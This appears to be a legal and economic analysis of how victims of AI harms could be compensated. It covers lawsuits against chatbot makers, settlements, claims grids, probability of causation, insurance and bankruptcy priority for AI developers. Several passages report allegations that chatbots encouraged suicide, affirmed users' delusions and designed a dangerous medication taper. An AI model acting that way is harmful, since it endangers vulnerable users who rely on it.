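In November 2025, the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed eight product liability suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and five against Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional companions (*Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies*, 2025). Eleven months later, it listed around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI alone, plus 29 copyright suits (*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns*, 2026). The law professor who runs the site calls the count unofficial, and one of the states listed as suing OpenAI, Pennsylvania, had sued Character.AI instead.

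The injuries vary widely. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) describes seven suits from November 2025 that involve deaths by suicide, and delusions that led to involuntary commitment, lost reputations and debt. The same group, now called Tech Justice Law (2026), filed three more suits in October 2026. One is for the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Their lawyers say ChatGPT convinced him over three months that life was suffering. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine.

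Some victims never used the product. In April, the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a similar suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

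In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the cases against OpenAI under one judge. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several basic questions in these cases that no court has settled. One is whether ChatGPT is a product, since product liability law does not cover services and OpenAI calls it a "software based service." Another is how a plaintiff can prove a design defect when nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. OpenAI may also have defenses under the First Amendment and under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

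Character.AI and Google avoided most of these questions in January 2026 by agreeing to settle suits by families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms, which protects the families' privacy but leaves anyone designing a claims grid without settlement amounts to start from. The asbestos trusts, by contrast, could base their scheduled values on thousands of earlier settlements.

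On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The complaints give examples ranging from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice, and also cover children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that teenagers use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

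States have an easier task than the families because they are suing under consumer protection laws. Under these laws, a state can generally collect penalties for misleading the public and does not have to prove that the product injured any particular person.

### Who gets Meta's money

The nearest comparison is Meta's August 2026 settlement with most states. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled in the second week of a trial over whether it had made its apps addictive to children. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

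About $12 billion of the main settlement is certain, and Meta will pay it over ten years. Meta owes the other $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settle with the states, pay similar penalties and make similar changes, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). The judge doubted this would happen, since those companies were not parties to the case, but she approved the deal the same day, the Daily Journal reported.

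All of this money goes to governments. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, earmarked for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media. The legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that New Jersey expects at least $525 million and Massachusetts at least $366 million. A girl who developed an eating disorder on Instagram gets no payment, though she may benefit from a counseling program or the new restrictions on teenagers' accounts, including a default limit of two hours a day.

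Programs make sense for a harm this widespread. If the states divided the certain $12 billion equally among the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, each would receive about $570, including those whom social media never hurt. But programs do little for people with serious injuries, who have to keep suing.

Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* reports that in March a jury in the first individual case in Los Angeles awarded the plaintiff $6 million against Meta and Google. The second plaintiff settled with three other companies but dropped his claim against Meta, without payment, days before jury selection. If 3,000 more people each won $6 million, the companies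 would owe them $18 billion, as much as Meta has promised all the states. If most of those cases ended like the second one, Meta would owe very little. Kentucky's Breathitt County Schools, the first district due for trial, also settled. Tucson's school district is next, in January 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*.

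The individual suits are hard to predict because the plaintiffs must prove what caused their problems. The platforms argue that teenage mental health is complex and has no clear cause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google and others lawsuits (re minors' social media addiction, USA)*. Before the next trials, the two sides fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

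### Five conditions

The earlier trusts suggest what a fund needs to pay individuals by fixed rules. It must be able to find the claimants, or at least reach them with a notice. It needs a record that each claimant came into contact with the product. Its staff must be able to check the injury from documents and identify the company responsible. Its trustees also need a rough forecast of how many people will claim to set a payment percentage.

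| | Claimants can be found | Exposure is on record | Injury can be checked | One developer can be identified | Numbers can be forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied books | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Roughly |
| Displaced work | Partly | Rarely | Partly | No | Poorly |
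| Suicide or psychosis after chatbot use | Yes | Yes, if chat logs survive | Yes, but rarely its cause | Usually | Poorly |

A harm can suit a trust even if it doesn't fully meet one of the conditions. Most asbestos workers, for example, handled several companies' products, so the trusts let them file a claim with each one.

### Copied books

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million digital copies of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Edelson, which worked on the case, describes this as the first settlement in the first certified copyright class action against an AI company.

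The settlement covers about 482,000 listed works and pays roughly $3,000 for each before legal fees. An author can search the list for her book, and if it is there, she does not have to show that anyone read the pirated copy or that she lost a sale. Like the Illinois law behind the Clearview suit, copyright law sets damages for each violation, from $750 to $150,000 per work, so the parties could bargain over a sum per book without measuring anyone's losses. Anthropic also agreed to add $3,000 for every work beyond 500,000, so a longer list would not reduce anybody's payment.

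The list is short compared with the seven million copies, partly because many of those were duplicates. To qualify, a book also needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a copyright registration made within certain time limits. An author who had never registered her book got nothing for the same copying. As with Purdue's rule on prescriptions, requiring records made claims easy to check but excluded people who lacked them.

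Anthropic could pay, so nobody needed a trust. But if the company had gone bankrupt, a trust could have taken over this settlement almost unchanged. The trustees would have known the number of claims before paying the first one, and no new claims over the same downloads would have appeared twenty years later.

### Wrong automated decisions

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to accuse people of receiving too much in welfare benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, a simple calculation that involved no machine learning. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income, and bill her for benefits she was entitled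 to.

The government had no legal basis for debts calculated this way. It had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government knew whom it had billed and what each person had paid, so refunding the money was straightforward and most people did not have to prove anything.

Compensation for everything else took much longer. In a 2021 settlement, the government added A$112 million, roughly the interest on the money. It did not agree to pay another A$475 million to people it had harmed until September 2025. A ledger can show that a woman paid A$2,000 she did not owe, but not that she stopped sleeping or borrowed from her sister to pay.

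Decisions about who gets a job are harder to correct. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, says software from Workday screened him out of more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says employers make the decisions. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

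Workday's customers have the applicants' names and email addresses, and the software's scores may still exist. So a trust could find the claimants and confirm that the software had assessed them, but not that any of them would have been hired. Suppose 200 equally good people apply for a job that pays $20,000 more than they could earn elsewhere, and the software wrongly removes 40 of them. At most one of the 40 would have gotten the job, and each lost a 1-in-200 chance at it, worth $100.

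The same small loss adds up when many employers use the same software. If the software removes a man from 100 such contests, he loses about a 39 percent chance of at least one offer, a chance worth nearly $8,000. A trust could use a scale like this to pay for lost chances, based on the number of recorded rejections. Its staff would first need a statistical study of Workday's data to estimate how much the software lowered older applicants' chances, a figure the claimants cannot supply.

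### Fraud with cloned voices

A woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson, crying and asking for $9,000 for bail. She sends the money and learns that evening that he was at work all day. Her bank records prove the loss, and a police report shows that she complained at the time.

She still can't say which company's software copied his voice. The thief probably used a false name, and she did not record the call. Even if she had, the thief may have run a free model on his own computer, in which case no company would have a log of what he made. A hidden watermark in the audio can identify the developer, but only if the developer added one. In 2025 Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful check on whether the speaker had agreed to be cloned. A court would be most likely to hold the companies behind those four responsible, but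 they also have the least reason to make their output traceable.

Thieves impersonated grandchildren before AI could clone a voice, so a developer will argue that this woman would have sent the money even if the caller hadn't used a cloned voice. In some such cases, that will be true.

A trust for one bankrupt voice-cloning company could pay victims who had kept a voicemail that matched the company's records, but they would be a small and rather arbitrary group. If the trust accepted sworn statements instead, it would also pay for scam calls made with other companies' software or with no software at all.

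### Losses for which the law gives no claim

An illustrator whose clients now use an image generator may have lost more money than any of these people. If the developer copied her drawings, she may have a copyright claim. She has no claim for the lost clients, because the law generally does not treat competition as a wrong. An English court applied this rule in 1410, when it rejected a suit by two Gloucester schoolmasters against a rival who had set up nearby and driven down their fees.

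A trust takes over a company's liabilities, so it pays nothing for harms the company isn't liable for. A student who learns less because a chatbot writes his essays could hardly sue, so a trust would have nothing to pay him. The eight states do mention harm to critical thinking in their complaints, and a state might win money partly on that basis.

A legislature can decide to pay people without finding anyone at fault. For decades, a United States program gave retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports, though it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Taxpayers funded it, and nobody had to show that a foreign factory had done something wrong. Workers displaced by AI need a similar program, because no bankruptcy court could create a claim for them.

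### Chatbots, suicide and psychosis

The chatbot cases are the most likely to produce a trust, because the injuries are grave and there could be many claims. In some ways these claims are easier to check than asbestos claims. A death certificate or hospital record documents the injury, and the user's account identifies the developer. The chat log can show every message with its date and time, a record of exposure that insulation workers did not have.

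The log may no longer exist, though. Users can delete their chats, and OpenAI has usually erased deleted chats within 30 days. A family may also have trouble getting into a dead person's account.

Forecasting the number of claims is much harder. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent may be discussing suicide, according to *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits* (Becker's Behavioral Health). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people worldwide. If one in 10,000 of the larger group led to a claim, a trust would receive about 120 claims, and if one in 100 did, about 12,000. The number of suits already in court is a poor guide, since the Boy Scouts faced 275 suits when they filed for bankruptcy and 82,000 claims nine months later.

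A trust that required only proof of exposure would accept many claims for harms the chatbot didn't cause. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 40 percent of them had used a chatbot in their last months, nearly 20,000 families a year could produce a record of use. A trust has to decide which of these deaths the product caused, and the evidence will often be ambiguous. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. He might have become just as ill without it, or he might have recovered in a week if it had told him to call his doctor.

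### One case in six

Comparing groups can quantify this uncertainty. The formula from the talc cases gives the probability of causation, the chance that a product caused a user's illness, as (RR − 1) ÷ RR. RR is the relative risk, the rate of the illness among users divided by the rate among similar non-users.

Suppose 50 of every 10,000 young adults have a first psychotic episode over some period, compared with 60 of every 10,000 heavy chatbot users. The relative risk is 1.2, and the probability of causation is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or one in six. The chatbot caused 10 of the 60 cases, but if nothing distinguishes those 10 from the rest, no claimant can show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their episode, and a court will reject all 60 claims.

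The table below keeps the same starting rate of 50 and values each injury at $100,000.

| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 users | Caused by the product | Chance in any one case | Court award to each | Payment in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60 | 10 | 17% | $0 | $16,700 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 25 | 33% | $0 | $33,300 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50% | $0 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 67% | $100,000 | $66,700 |

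Under the ordinary rule, the developer pays too little when the relative risk is below 2 and too much when it is above 2. At a relative risk of 1.2, the developer pays nothing for $1 million of harm it caused, and at 3 it pays $15 million for $10 million of harm. The underpayment matters more for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because a small increase in risk can injure a very large number of people.

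There is no accepted relative risk for chatbots, and estimating one will be difficult. People who are becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely or awake all night, which would make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. An average can also hide a much higher risk to a few people. If a chatbot has no effect on most people but triples the risk for those with a family history of psychosis, the average relative risk might be 1.2, and a court that relied on it would reject the claims of people who should win.

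Chat logs help estimate the probability that a chatbot caused a particular person's harm. That probability is higher if the chatbot agreed with a man that his neighbors were poisoning him, and lower if he mostly used it for recipes. But a log cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

### Payment in proportion to probability

Instead of following the all-or-nothing rule, a trust can pay each claimant the value of her injury multiplied by the probability that the product caused it. At a relative risk of 1.2, all 60 people receive about $16,700, and the developer pays $1 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. The 10 people whom the chatbot injured get a sixth of their losses, and the other 50 get money for an illness it did not cause. That is unfair to the 10, but they would have gotten nothing in court.

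In 1982, British Nuclear Fuels and its unions created a scheme that works this way for radiation workers with cancer. It pays in full if the probability of causation is at least 50 percent, three-quarters from 40 to 50 percent, half from 30 to 40, and a quarter from 20 to 30. Below 20 percent it pays nothing, so a worker with a relative risk of 1.2 would narrowly fail to qualify. The American program for nuclear weapons workers keeps the 50 percent threshold but uses the highest plausible estimate of the probability, so scientific uncertainty favors the worker.

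Both schemes had much better data than a chatbot trust would have. Many workers wore badges that measured their radiation dose, and researchers had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades. Nobody knows yet what the equivalent of a dose is for chatbot use. It could be hours of use, the number of messages, or a single terrible conversation.

Proportional payment also creates more claims to process. A trust that could identify the 10 injured people would review 10 files instead of 60. If each review costs $3,000, the 50 extra reviews add $150,000, or 15 percent of the $1 million the trust pays out. The method is worth that cost for a serious injury, but for a $500 loss the trust would spend $3,000 on a review to pay one-sixth of the loss, or $83.

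### Several developers

Probability of causation concerns whether a chatbot or cloned voice caused a harm, but a claimant may also be unable to say whose product it was. Under market-share liability, the rule that California's Supreme Court adopted for the pregnancy drug DES, each maker pays in proportion to its sales. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the injured daughters of women who took it had to sue enough of them to cover a substantial share of the market. In 1989 New York's highest court went further, using national market shares and holding a maker liable even if it could prove that it had not made a particular mother's pills.

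The rule worked for DES because the pills were essentially identical, so a company with 10 percent of sales had probably caused about 10 percent of the injuries. Most courts refused to extend the rule to asbestos, partly because some asbestos products released far more fiber than others.

AI products differ at least as much. Levy reports that the states suing OpenAI say ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. Its share of the harm could differ, since a small companion app aimed at lonely teenagers could be much more dangerous per user. A voice-cloning service with 5 percent of sales and no check on consent might be the one most thieves use. A free model that anyone can download has no sales and so no market share.

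A settlement could weight each company's share of the cost by the risk its service poses. Suppose testers try to clone a stranger's voice without consent 100 times on each of two companies' services, and succeed 90 times on the first and 10 on the second. If the companies have equal sales, the first should pay 90 percent. This would reward the second company for its safeguards, but the shares would depend heavily on how the testers designed the test.

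Chatbot claims rarely need any of this, because accounts and logs identify the developers. If a woman sent 70 percent of her messages to one company's chatbot and 30 percent to another's, a trust can start with those shares when dividing responsibility, then adjust them for what each chatbot told her.

### A sample claims grid

The grid below is for suicide and psychosis linked to one developer's chatbot. The values are invented. Those in the second row are one-sixth of those in the first, as they would be at a relative risk of 1.2.

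| Injury | Evidence | Scheduled value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, after the chatbot encouraged it | Death certificate, chat log | $900,000 |
| Suicide, after heavy use without such messages | Death certificate, record of use | $150,000 |
| First psychosis with a hospital stay, after the chatbot affirmed the delusion | Hospital records, chat log | $240,000 |
| The same, with an earlier diagnosis | Hospital records from before and after, chat log | $80,000 |
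| Debt or a lost job during a delusion, no hospital stay | Financial or work records, chat log | Up to $25,000 |
| Distress or dependence, no treatment | Sworn statement | $1,000 |

A family in the second row would receive $37,500 at a payment percentage of 25, the median RAND found among asbestos trusts. If their lawyer charged 40 percent, they would keep $22,500.

The first weakness is that reviewers could disagree about what "encouraged" means. In the Habib case, the lawyers describe months of philosophical conversation about suffering. One reviewer could read that as encouragement and another as an ordinary discussion of philosophy, so $750,000 would depend on who reviewed the claim. An asbestos trust's doctors sometimes disagree about an X-ray, but they have agreed standards for reading one. A trust could write detailed definitions and have two people read each log, but this would bring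 back much of the expense that a grid is meant to avoid.

The most valuable claims depend on the log, which the developer holds. If a son had deleted his chats, his family's claim would drop from the first row of the grid to the second, or out of the grid if the record of use was gone too. A fair rule would presume in the family's favor if the developer had failed to keep logs after it knew of the danger, but that would not help if the user had erased them himself.

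The lower value for people with an earlier diagnosis is also hard to defend. Under tort law's thin-skull rule, a defendant is liable for the whole injury even if the victim's existing condition made it worse. People with bipolar disorder are among those whom a chatbot's safeguards should protect most. The discount makes sense only as an estimate of how many of them would have gone to the hospital anyway, and nobody knows how many would have.

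Claims in the last row, which pays the least per person, could use up the fund. If 200 families qualified for the first row at full value, they would receive $180 million. If a million people signed the sworn statement for the last row, they would receive $1 billion. The Manville Trust had this problem with mild injuries, and a trust for a company with hundreds of millions of users could have it on a far larger scale. The trust could reserve most of its money for deaths and hospital stays, or drop the last row, which would leave many people with real but minor injuries unpaid.

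The grid leaves out the families from Tumbler Ridge, who would need a separate row. The evidence for their claims would come from their attacker's account.

The values would also soon become inaccurate. An asbestos fiber from 1962 was as dangerous as one from 1972, so the trusts could use decades of medical research. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. If that worked, a relative risk measured in the summer of 2025 would be too high for someone who fell ill that winter. By the time researchers had measured the new model's risk, most users would probably have moved on to another model.

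## What would be left if an AI developer became insolvent

A claims grid sets a value on an injury, but what a family receives depends on how much the developer still owns when it files for bankruptcy and on who else it owes. The developer's ability to pay also matters long before bankruptcy, because a company that could never pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one.

### The judgment-proof problem

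A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages that a court could order against it. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company has assets A and could cause an accident that does harm H, which is larger than A. It can spend x on precautions, and the probability of the accident, p(x), falls as x rises.

cost to society = x + p(x) × H

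cost to the company = x + p(x) × A

When an accident could do more harm than a company can pay for, a self-interested company that minimizes its own expected costs takes only as much care as would make sense if the harm equaled its assets. A company with $1 billion that could do $100 billion of damage therefore ignores 99 percent of that damage when deciding how much care to take.

How much the risk of insolvency matters depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a new model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but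 carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release might convince a jury that the developer had been careful, and it would then keep its assets. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives better incentives when a disaster could bankrupt the developer. Negligence also gives the company's lawyers an argument for spending on safety.

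He is right about the direction, but another of his examples suggests that the advantage is limited. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns apply Shavell's formulas.

| Safety program | Price | Risk of disaster | Cost to society | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
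| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive program, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one. Negligence improves on this if courts accept the advanced program as reasonable care, because spending $50 million on that program then protects the developer fully from liability, while the basic program costs it $60 million. If courts insist on the comprehensive program, the developer will choose to be negligent, because complying would cost $200 million instead of $60 million. On these numbers, a developer needs assets of $30 billion before it chooses the comprehensive program under negligence, and $37.5 billion under strict liability.

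Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could follow the industry's best practice, cause a disaster and owe nothing under negligence. To address insolvency, Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Courts would add them in smaller cases that the developer can afford, if the same kind of failure could have caused a disaster too large for it to pay for.

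Suppose a flaw causes 100 accidents a year that cost $10 million each, and also carries a 1 percent yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The developer has $200 billion, so a disaster would leave $800 billion of harm unpaid, which is an expected $8 billion a year. Adding $80 million to the award for each of the 100 accidents would make the developer face the full expected cost of the flaw.

Weil's plan would require large changes in the law. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. The plan also works only if small accidents precede a disaster. A developer that pays an extra $8 billion a year to the victims of small accidents has that much less for the victims of a disaster, unless a legislature directs the money to a fund.

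Strict liability still has a clear advantage for victims. A trust takes over the developer's legal defenses along with its debts, so under negligence, the victims of a careful developer would have no valid claims against it. Under strict liability, they would at least share the remaining assets. Ramakrishnan would narrow this gap by letting a jury infer negligence whenever a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a suicide.

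### What the developers have

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The price fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4, according to Fortune, it was about 45 percent above $83, which implies a company value of about $2.2 trillion.

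According to the prospectus accounts reviewed in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It reported a loss of $80 billion, nearly all of it from an accounting change in the value of notes it had issued to investors. Without that and a few other items, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its flotation.

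Anthropic's owners have about $2.2 trillion to lose, more than twice the damage from the smaller disaster in Ramakrishnan's example, so they have a strong reason to want precautions. But compensating victims takes cash, and most of that value reflects investors' expectations of future profits. A disaster that ended those expectations would wipe out the owners, and victims could not collect the lost value.

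The cash may not last either. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the cash at $131 billion. Either total is five or six times the cash the company held.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Cape Fear Advisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported 2025 results as $13.07 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Both revenue and losses have since grown quickly. The Next Web reported $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

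A $20 billion bill is a reasonable test of whether a developer is judgment-proof. A loss of that size is conceivable, since the insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated that one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in July 2024. Anthropic could pay $20 billion from its cash and have about $100 billion left. OpenAI would have to pay with investors' money and ask them for more just after a disaster. A $200 billion bill would take everything Anthropic had before the flotation and most or all of what it raised. No developer could pay $1 trillion in cash.

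Much smaller bills would bankrupt most other AI companies. Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. Many start-ups build an app on a large developer's model and own little apart from their brand. Suppose such a start-up has $20 million and runs a companion chatbot, and 500 families have claims worth $900,000 each, the top value in the sample grid. It would owe $450 million and could pay about 4 cents on the dollar. The families would do better to sue the developer of the underlying model as well. The developer would answer that the start-up wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose to market it to teenagers.

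The first trust for victims of an AI company is therefore more likely to come from a small company than from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it will probably have very little money. A trust with too little money is not worth setting up. If reviewing each of 500 claims costs $3,000, the reviews alone use $1.5 million of the $20 million.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other reasons why developers may take too little care, including the race for market share and founders' optimism. He thinks market pressure works worst for catastrophes that hurt people who are not the company's customers. These people can't take their business elsewhere, so they depend more on the company's ability to pay. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, which gives him an interest in the remedy he proposes, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

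### Insurers are leaving

Insurers helped fund the Boy Scouts and Manville trusts, but they would probably contribute much less to a trust for an AI developer's victims.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may lack expertise as well as money.

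These warnings are not forecasts, because companies put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot sue them later for hiding one. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance has already covered only part of one large loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. If a customer with such a promise pays its own injured patients or clients, it can claim the money from Anthropic.

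Insurers are also withdrawing coverage for AI-related damage from companies that use AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. A patient harmed by a pharmacy's AI prescription checker might then find that neither the developer nor the pharmacy is insured for her injury.

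Whether insurance would pay also depends on the type of policy. The asbestos companies and the Boy Scouts had old policies that covered any injury occurring while they were in force, even if the victim sued forty years later. Technology companies usually buy professional liability cover that pays only for claims made during the policy period. Once a bankrupt developer stops paying premiums, that cover generally ends, unless it buys an extension for late claims. A person who discovers her injury ten years later would probably have no policy to claim on, even if insurers had never excluded AI.

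### Who gets paid first

Suppose a developer's model causes a disaster, and the developer files for Chapter 11 with $50 billion in cash and other assets. It owes $20 billion to lenders who hold its chips and buildings as collateral, and they get paid first from what the collateral fetches. The costs of the case, such as lawyers' fees and the expense of running the business, come next, along with some wages and taxes that the table leaves out. Injury victims then share the rest with every other unsecured creditor, in proportion to what each is owed.

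| | Amount owed | Amount paid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders with collateral | $20 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
| Costs of the case | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| Injury victims | $100 billion | $14 billion | 14% |
| Suppliers of computing power | $80 billion | $11.2 billion | 14% |
| Other unsecured creditors | $20 billion | $2.8 billion | 14% |
| Shareholders | | Nothing | |

A woman with a $500,000 claim gets $70,000 before legal fees, and less at first if the trust holds money back for future claimants.

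The suppliers' claim is unusual and could be very large. A bankrupt company can reject a contract, but the other side then has a claim for its loss. A cloud company that expected $80 billion for computers the developer will never use therefore ranks alongside injured people. If those contracts had been cancellable, the victims' rate would be 23 percent and the woman would get about $117,000. A cloud company has to subtract whatever it can earn by renting the computers to others, so its claim would be small while computing power is scarce. The claim would be largest if the disaster had reduced demand for AI generally.

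Investors rank last in an insolvency only if they hold shares. The notes behind Anthropic's $80 billion loss were convertible, so investors could exchange them for shares. Mowshowitz considers them as good as converted. If a developer failed while such notes were outstanding, their holders would be creditors and would share whatever was left with the victims.

Government claims could also be very large, because eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 alone. In a liquidation, the Bankruptcy Code puts penalties and punitive damages behind ordinary unsecured claims, which would help victims. But states also claim for their own costs, and the Purdue plan gave governments most of the money.

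Purdue's creditors could threaten to sue over the money the Sacklers had taken out of the company, which helped produce a settlement. An AI developer's creditors would probably lack this advantage, because AI developers have paid most of their money to suppliers of computing power. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft is also a major shareholder, but it supplied real computing services in return, so a court would have little reason to take the money back.

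### What the assets might fetch

Cash holds its value in a disaster. Little else that a developer owns would.

A model's weights cost billions of dollars to produce, but their resale price would depend on what caused the harm. If the harm came from one product, such as a companion feature for teenagers, a rival might pay nearly full price for the underlying model. If the model itself had done something dangerous and nobody could explain why, few companies would want it. Regulators could also forbid the sale. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A similar order would prevent an AI developer's creditors from selling its model.

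A model's weights also lose value quickly. Purdue spent more than six years in bankruptcy, and its drugs still had buyers at the end. A developer that filed on the same day in September 2019 would have emerged in May 2026 with a model older than GPT-3. Creditors would therefore want a sale within weeks, like the one General Motors completed in forty days. That would leave little time to find people who did not know they were injured or to negotiate on their behalf, and the buyer would want the model free and clear of their claims.

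Selling the model would also be a problem if it was still unsafe, because the sale would raise money for one group of victims by exposing another group to the same risk. In Purdue's case, the court dealt with this by restricting the successor company's marketing. Judges know how to write such an order for pills but have much less experience with a general-purpose model whose buyer plans to retrain it.

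Chips are easier to sell because they work equally well for anyone's model. But Anthropic owned few when it filed its prospectus. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital items in the first half of 2026, compared with $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter alone. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips. Lenders often take chips as collateral, in which case victims get only what remains after the loan is repaid.

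Contracts for computing power could be worth money too. A bankrupt company can often transfer a contract to a buyer, even if the supplier objects. If a contract has three years left at $1 billion a month and the market price has risen to $1.2 billion, a buyer might pay up to $7.2 billion for it. If the market price has fallen to $800 million, the contract has no buyer and the supplier has a claim for $7.2 billion. Contracts with customers are less dependable, since many customers can leave at short notice and probably would after a disaster.

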